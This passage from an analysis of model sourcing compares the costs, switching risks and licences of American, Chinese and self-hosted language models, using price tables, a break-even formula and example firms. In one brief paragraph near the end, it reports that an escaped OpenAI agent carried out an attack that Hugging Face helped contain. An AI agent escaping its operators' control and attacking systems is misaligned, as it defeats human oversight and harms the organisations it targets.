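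Few companies in Europe or India could ban a foreign tool as easily as Alibaba did, because they have no comparable model of their own. Alibaba's ban is therefore a poor guide to what other foreign customers will do. It does show that a company may reject a good foreign tool because it doesn't want a rival country's lab to read its code. Some American companies reject DeepSeek for much the same reason.

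### How much warning a developer gets

A closed service can disappear faster than developers can replace it. In June, Anthropic shut off both models within hours of receiving the letter. The only useful preparation is to have a second model already tested in the product, with the prompts adjusted and the contract signed.

In June, GPT-5.5 would have worked as a second model because the order named only Anthropic's models. But if Washington restricted foreign access to every frontier model, a company in Paris with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would lose access to both. A weaker model on its own servers would be a better backup, even if the company never normally used it. An American company mostly has to worry about orders against a single lab, so a second closed supplier protects it fairly well.

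Developers also lose access to models for non-political reasons. Labs regularly retire old models, as Moonshot is doing with its K2 models at the end of December, and they usually give notice. A developer who is ready to replace a retired model has already done much of the preparation needed for a sudden cut-off.

Users of downloaded models are likely to get more time, but they can lose the model in more ways. The Kaspersky ban gave customers about 100 days before updates stopped, and the removal of Huawei's equipment took years. Federal suppliers are the exception, because the DHS order took effect immediately. A private customer can also act faster than a legislature. If a hospital stops accepting Chinese models, its software supplier has until the next contract renewal to switch to a different model, even if the Chinese one is legal.

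Licences change more predictably. A new licence normally applies to the next release, and a copy that a company downloaded under the MIT or Apache licence keeps its old terms. The company should save the licence text with the weights and record the date, because the lab can change its website and the company may have trouble proving years later which terms it accepted.

The danger that takes longest to develop is that a model falls behind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that a new Commerce Department rule in November and a clampdown by American labs are cutting Chinese developers off from methods they have long relied on. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten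 Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. But it is a reason not to assume that Chinese open-weight models will keep improving at their 2026 pace. A company that sells a coding assistant should budget for a move to another model even if no government bans the one it uses.

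## Comparing the options for one workload

The application in the earlier example sends 1 billion input tokens and receives 200 million output tokens a month. Its developer can use a closed American model, a Chinese lab's own service, or a Chinese open-weight model run by an American host. They can also self-host the Chinese model, use an American or European open-weight model, or send different tasks to different models.

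### Six options and their bills

The table gives one example of each option. The prices for models on an American host come from Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for customers. DeepSeek's price comes from Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, which lists what nine companies charge for that model. The self-hosting figure uses rental rates from *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a July 2026 test of hardware for coding assistants by the Belgian research centre imec.

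| Option | Example | Monthly bill | Who receives the requests | What could force a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | GPT-6.2 Sol | $4,000 | OpenAI | A government order, or OpenAI retiring the model |
| Chinese lab's own service | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $270 off-peak, $540 at peak times | DeepSeek | A ban, a customer's objection, or DeepSeek retiring the model |
| Chinese model on an American host | GLM-5.3-Flash | $250 | The host | A rule against hosting it, or a customer's objection |
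| Self-hosted Chinese model | DeepSeek V4 Flash on four rented Nvidia H200 chips | About $10,200, before staff | Only the developer | Purchasing rules, or a customer's objection |
| American open model on an American host | gpt-oss-120b | $270 | The host | Every host dropping it |
| Mix | 80% of tokens to GPT-6 Luna, 20% to GPT-6.2 Sol | $960 | OpenAI | As for a closed model, though perhaps for only some of the tasks |

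These models aren't equally good, and gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025. A European company could use Mistral Large 3 in much the same way.

Customers of a lab's own service have to accept its timetable. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that in four days it would start sending all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash. It said the new model was better and cheaper, but customers who had tuned their prompts for V4 Pro had four days to check that those prompts still worked. A company running its own copy of V4 Pro could keep using it.

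Some large companies already use open models for part of their AI work. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, a share it wants to raise to 70% within a year, according to a Financial Times report cited in 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). In January, Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI this year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It now sends some users' requests to open models.

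A mix doesn't have to include a Chinese model. If GLM-5.3-Flash replaced Luna in the table's example, the bill would rise from $960 to $1,000.

### The break-even chance of a forced switch

The yearly cost of any option is

*U* + *O* + (*q* × *S*) + *L*

*U* is the usage cost, the total of twelve monthly bills. *O* is the operating cost, including engineers, monitoring and legal review. *S* is the switching cost, and *q* is the chance of a forced switch during the year. *L* is the expected loss from security failures, which is the chance of each kind of failure multiplied by its cost, added together.

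Suppose two models do the job equally well and have the same *O* and *L*, and only the cheaper one might have to be replaced. The cheaper model wins unless *q* is higher than the break-even chance:

break-even chance = yearly saving / switching cost

The examples below assume a switching cost of $200,000. TianPan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, estimates that migration routinely takes 20–50% of the original development time. On that estimate, $200,000 would be a plausible switching cost for a product that cost between $400,000 and $1 million to build.

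At its launch price, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $11,000 a month for this application, and GLM-5.3-Flash costs $250. Replacing Sol with GLM saves $10,750 a month, or $129,000 a year. Dividing the annual saving by $200,000 gives a break-even chance of about 65%. The same calculation for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna gives an annual saving of $23,400 and a break-even chance of about 12%.

| American model | Replacement on an American host | Yearly saving | Break-even chance |
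|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, launch price | GLM-5.3-Flash | $129,000 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, launch price | GLM-5.3-Flash | $23,400 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the July price cut | GLM-5.3-Flash | $2,280 | 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GLM-5.3-Flash | $45,000 | 23% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GLM-5.3 | $20,640 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GLM-5.3-Flash | None (costs $600 more) | None |

OpenAI's price cuts changed these results more than any political event did. The July cut to Luna, listed in the OpenAI developer forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lowered the break-even chance from 12% to about 1%. With the newer GPT-6 Luna, there is no saving left to weigh against the risk.

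Nobody has good data on *q*, but a developer only has to judge whether it is above or below the break-even chance. If the break-even chance is 65% a year, *q* seems well below it for an ordinary American business, since no federal law has yet forced one to stop using a Chinese open-weight model. If it is 10%, sensible people could disagree about whether *q* is higher or lower.

The simple calculation makes the cheaper model look somewhat better than it is, because it ignores that a forced switch also ends the saving. If the switch comes halfway through the year on average, the break-even chance is the yearly saving divided by the sum of the switching cost and half the yearly saving. That lowers the 65% figure to 49% and the 12% figure to 11%.

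Developers with an existing product also have to pay for the move to the cheaper model. If that costs another $200,000, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol at its launch price takes about 19 months to pay off. Replacing GPT-6.2 Sol with GLM-5.3-Flash takes almost four and a half years to pay off, and neither model is likely to stay competitive for that long. The break-even figures are therefore most useful for new products.

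American models can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June, so *q* should be the extra chance of a forced switch that comes with choosing the Chinese model. If a developer puts the chance of a forced switch at 5% for Sol and 15% for GLM-5.3, *q* is 10%, and that is the figure to compare with the break-even chance. Many disruptions have nothing to do with politics. Rallies summarises an IBM survey in which 1,000 executives reported an average of six AI disruptions in two years, with price increases among the causes.

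### A self-hosting estimate

At imec's prices, renting four H200 chips to run DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about $122,000 a year. Buying them costs about $32,000 a year when spread over five years, before electricity and maintenance. Someone also has to run them, and IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $275,000 a year for a specialist engineer. A quarter of that engineer's time would cost about $69,000 a year.

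Owning the chips would therefore cost about $101,000 a year. For the same usage, Fireworks charges $6,480 a year for the newer V4.1 Flash, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $48,000. Chip rental prices vary too much to estimate the cost of renting precisely. In October the older H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while Fireworks lists it at $8.

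Self-hosting is expensive here because the chips would be idle most of the time. The application generates about 77 output tokens per second on average, and imec's four chips managed 1,381 per second with 32 coding sessions running at once, so they would be only about 6% busy. In *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil, an engineer at the insurer GEICO, measured the effect of idle time in about 100 test runs and found that the cost per token on the same chip and model could vary by as much as 36 times. Patil points out that many cost calculators assume the chip is fully busy.

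imec calculated that the four chips would have to be 89% busy, day and night for five years, to beat DeepSeek's own price. It says that even well-run systems rarely exceed 25–35%.

The result was different for GLM-5.2, a larger model that competes with expensive ones. Running on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, it solved 63.3% of imec's coding tasks, compared with 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Owning the chips cost less than paying the API price if they were busy at least 15% of the time. But with just eight programmers using the system at once, they waited about three times as long as they would have with Claude. imec advises buying chips for control, privacy or speed, not for cost alone.

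Sai Molige of the security company Forescout makes a stronger case for self-hosting in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, saying that Chinese models make financial sense for non-sensitive work at scale, provided that the business using them self-hosts and audits them. For the example application, self-hosting would cancel the saving, so an American host is the better choice if the data isn't sensitive.

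### What changes the answer

The saving grows with usage, but most of the switching cost doesn't. At about four and a half times the example's volume, replacing GPT-6.2 Sol with GLM-5.3-Flash saves $200,000 a year, enough to pay for a forced switch every year. At a tenth of the example's volume, it saves $4,500 a year, which covers the expected cost of a forced switch only if the chance of one is below about 2% a year. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of the software company Smartsheet, told IT Brew that his company mostly uses frontier models now because it wants to get products to market quickly, and will "optimize for cost" as usage grows.

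A small difference in quality can cancel a large saving. At API prices, imec's 64 coding tasks cost $2.13 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $98 with Opus 4.8, but DeepSeek solved only 41.9% of them. If the developer retries failed tasks, as in the earlier price example, Opus is cheaper once each failure costs more than about $3 to find and fix, or a few minutes of a programmer's time. Retrying may never work on tasks that are too hard for DeepSeek, which would favour Opus even more.

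Sensitive data usually rules out a Chinese lab's own service, and it can make an American host more expensive. Fireworks doesn't retain customers' data by default, but for some models it offers to process requests only in the United States, for 50% more. If that applied to GLM-5.3, the monthly bill would rise from $2,280 to $3,420. GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $4,400 with OpenAI's 10% regional surcharge, so the break-even chance would fall from 10% to about 6%. Fireworks waives its surcharge for Meta's Muse Spark Open, which costs $2,100.

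A government agency or hospital that refuses Chinese models can matter more to its supplier than any of these prices.

### Making a model easy to replace

Many developers send all their requests through software that gives different labs' APIs a common format. Pan (2026), in *The Hidden Switching Costs of LLM Vendor Lock-In*, estimates that this removes only about 20% of the switching cost. That would reduce the $200,000 switching cost to about $160,000. The rest comes from prompts written around one model's habits, tests adjusted to what it refuses, search indexes that don't work with another model, and users' expectations.

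The developer can reduce it further by keeping a separate set of prompts for each model and saving real tasks with known good answers. Keeping the original documents lets the developer rebuild a search index. Continuously sending a small share of live requests to a second model also helps, because the developer can fix that model's problems before an emergency.

Companies seem to underestimate the work of switching AI vendors. Zapier surveyed 542 executives at large American companies and found that 89% believed they could switch within a month. But 58% of those who had tried said the move failed or took far more effort than expected. Zapier sells software that connects different AI tools, so it benefits if companies worry about lock-in, but its figures are a good reason to rehearse a switch.

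If preparation lowers the switching cost from $200,000 to $50,000, the break-even chance for replacing GPT-6.2 Sol with GLM-5.3 rises from 10% to 41%. With a 10% yearly chance of a forced switch, the preparation is worth $15,000 a year. It is worth more if it also helps the developer take advantage of price cuts or replace retired models.

Changing the host is much easier than changing the model. Nine companies, including DeepSeek, sell V4.1 Flash through Merge, so a developer can switch between them without rewriting prompts. But one of them limits answers to 64,000 tokens, while the others allow 384,000.

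A single ban on Chinese models could remove both Kimi and GLM, so a company using either needs a backup from outside China. An open-weight backup can also be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain an attack by an escaped OpenAI agent, ITPro reports. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned afterwards that safeguards on closed models can block defenders as well as attackers.

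### Where the formula fails

The formula works badly for rare, very large losses. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a data breach that would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, slightly more than the saving from replacing GPT-6.2 Sol with GLM-5.3-Flash. A large bank might accept that risk, but the breach would bankrupt a startup with $5 million in cash.

The estimate is also unreliable. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $5,000 and the cheaper model is the better choice, but no developer could measure the difference between that chance and the original estimate. Security tests can show that one model resists hijacking better than another, but not how often attackers will target a particular product or what they could steal from it.

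For losses of this kind, setting a firm limit is better than calculating an average. A company can decide that no agent may reach its full customer database, however much money that access would save.

The formula also leaves out the sales a company loses while its product isn't working. An emergency switch will probably cost more than a planned one, so a developer who expects little warning should use a higher figure for *S*.

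### A startup, a hospital supplier and a defence contractor

A startup building a new tool to sort customers' emails, with no government customers and no existing product to migrate, could choose any of the six options. It should try GPT-6 Luna first, because Luna costs $50 a month less than GLM-5.3-Flash. If Luna makes too many mistakes and GLM-5.3-Flash does as well as GPT-6.2 Sol, the Chinese model is a reasonable choice. It would save $45,000 a year compared with Sol, and the startup could plan from the beginning for a later switch to another model. However, a future buyer with federal contracts might want the Chinese model removed.

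A hospital supplier whose software summarises doctors' notes has fewer options. It needs a host that will sign the agreement required by HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Fireworks offers one, so the supplier could run GLM-5.3 there, but some hospitals may refuse a Chinese model. With processing only in the United States, Muse Spark Open is also cheaper, at $2,100 a month against $3,420 for GLM-5.3 if the surcharge applies. The supplier should test Muse Spark Open first and pay for GPT-6.2 Sol if it leaves out important details, because one missed drug allergy could cost far more than a year of tokens. If a hospital won't let its notes leave the building, the supplier will have to self-host and set its prices to cover the cost.

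The defence contractor shouldn't base its decision on the break-even chance, because it could lose a contract as well as having to pay the switching cost. A 1% yearly chance of losing a contract worth $5 million in profit is an expected loss of $50,000 a year, which already exceeds the saving from GLM-5.3-Flash. The contractor should avoid Chinese models, and use them in internal tools only if its lawyers have approved them. It also needs an alternative to Claude because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

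For unclassified work, the contractor could use GPT-6.2 Sol through OpenAI's FedRAMP service for $4,400 a month, if the contract allows it. For a network with no outside connection, it could run gpt-oss-120b on its own machines. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware at $30,000 for a capacity of about 139 million tokens a month when run during working hours. Two sets would cost $60,000 and could generate the example's 200 million output tokens, but gpt-oss-120b is much weaker than Sol.
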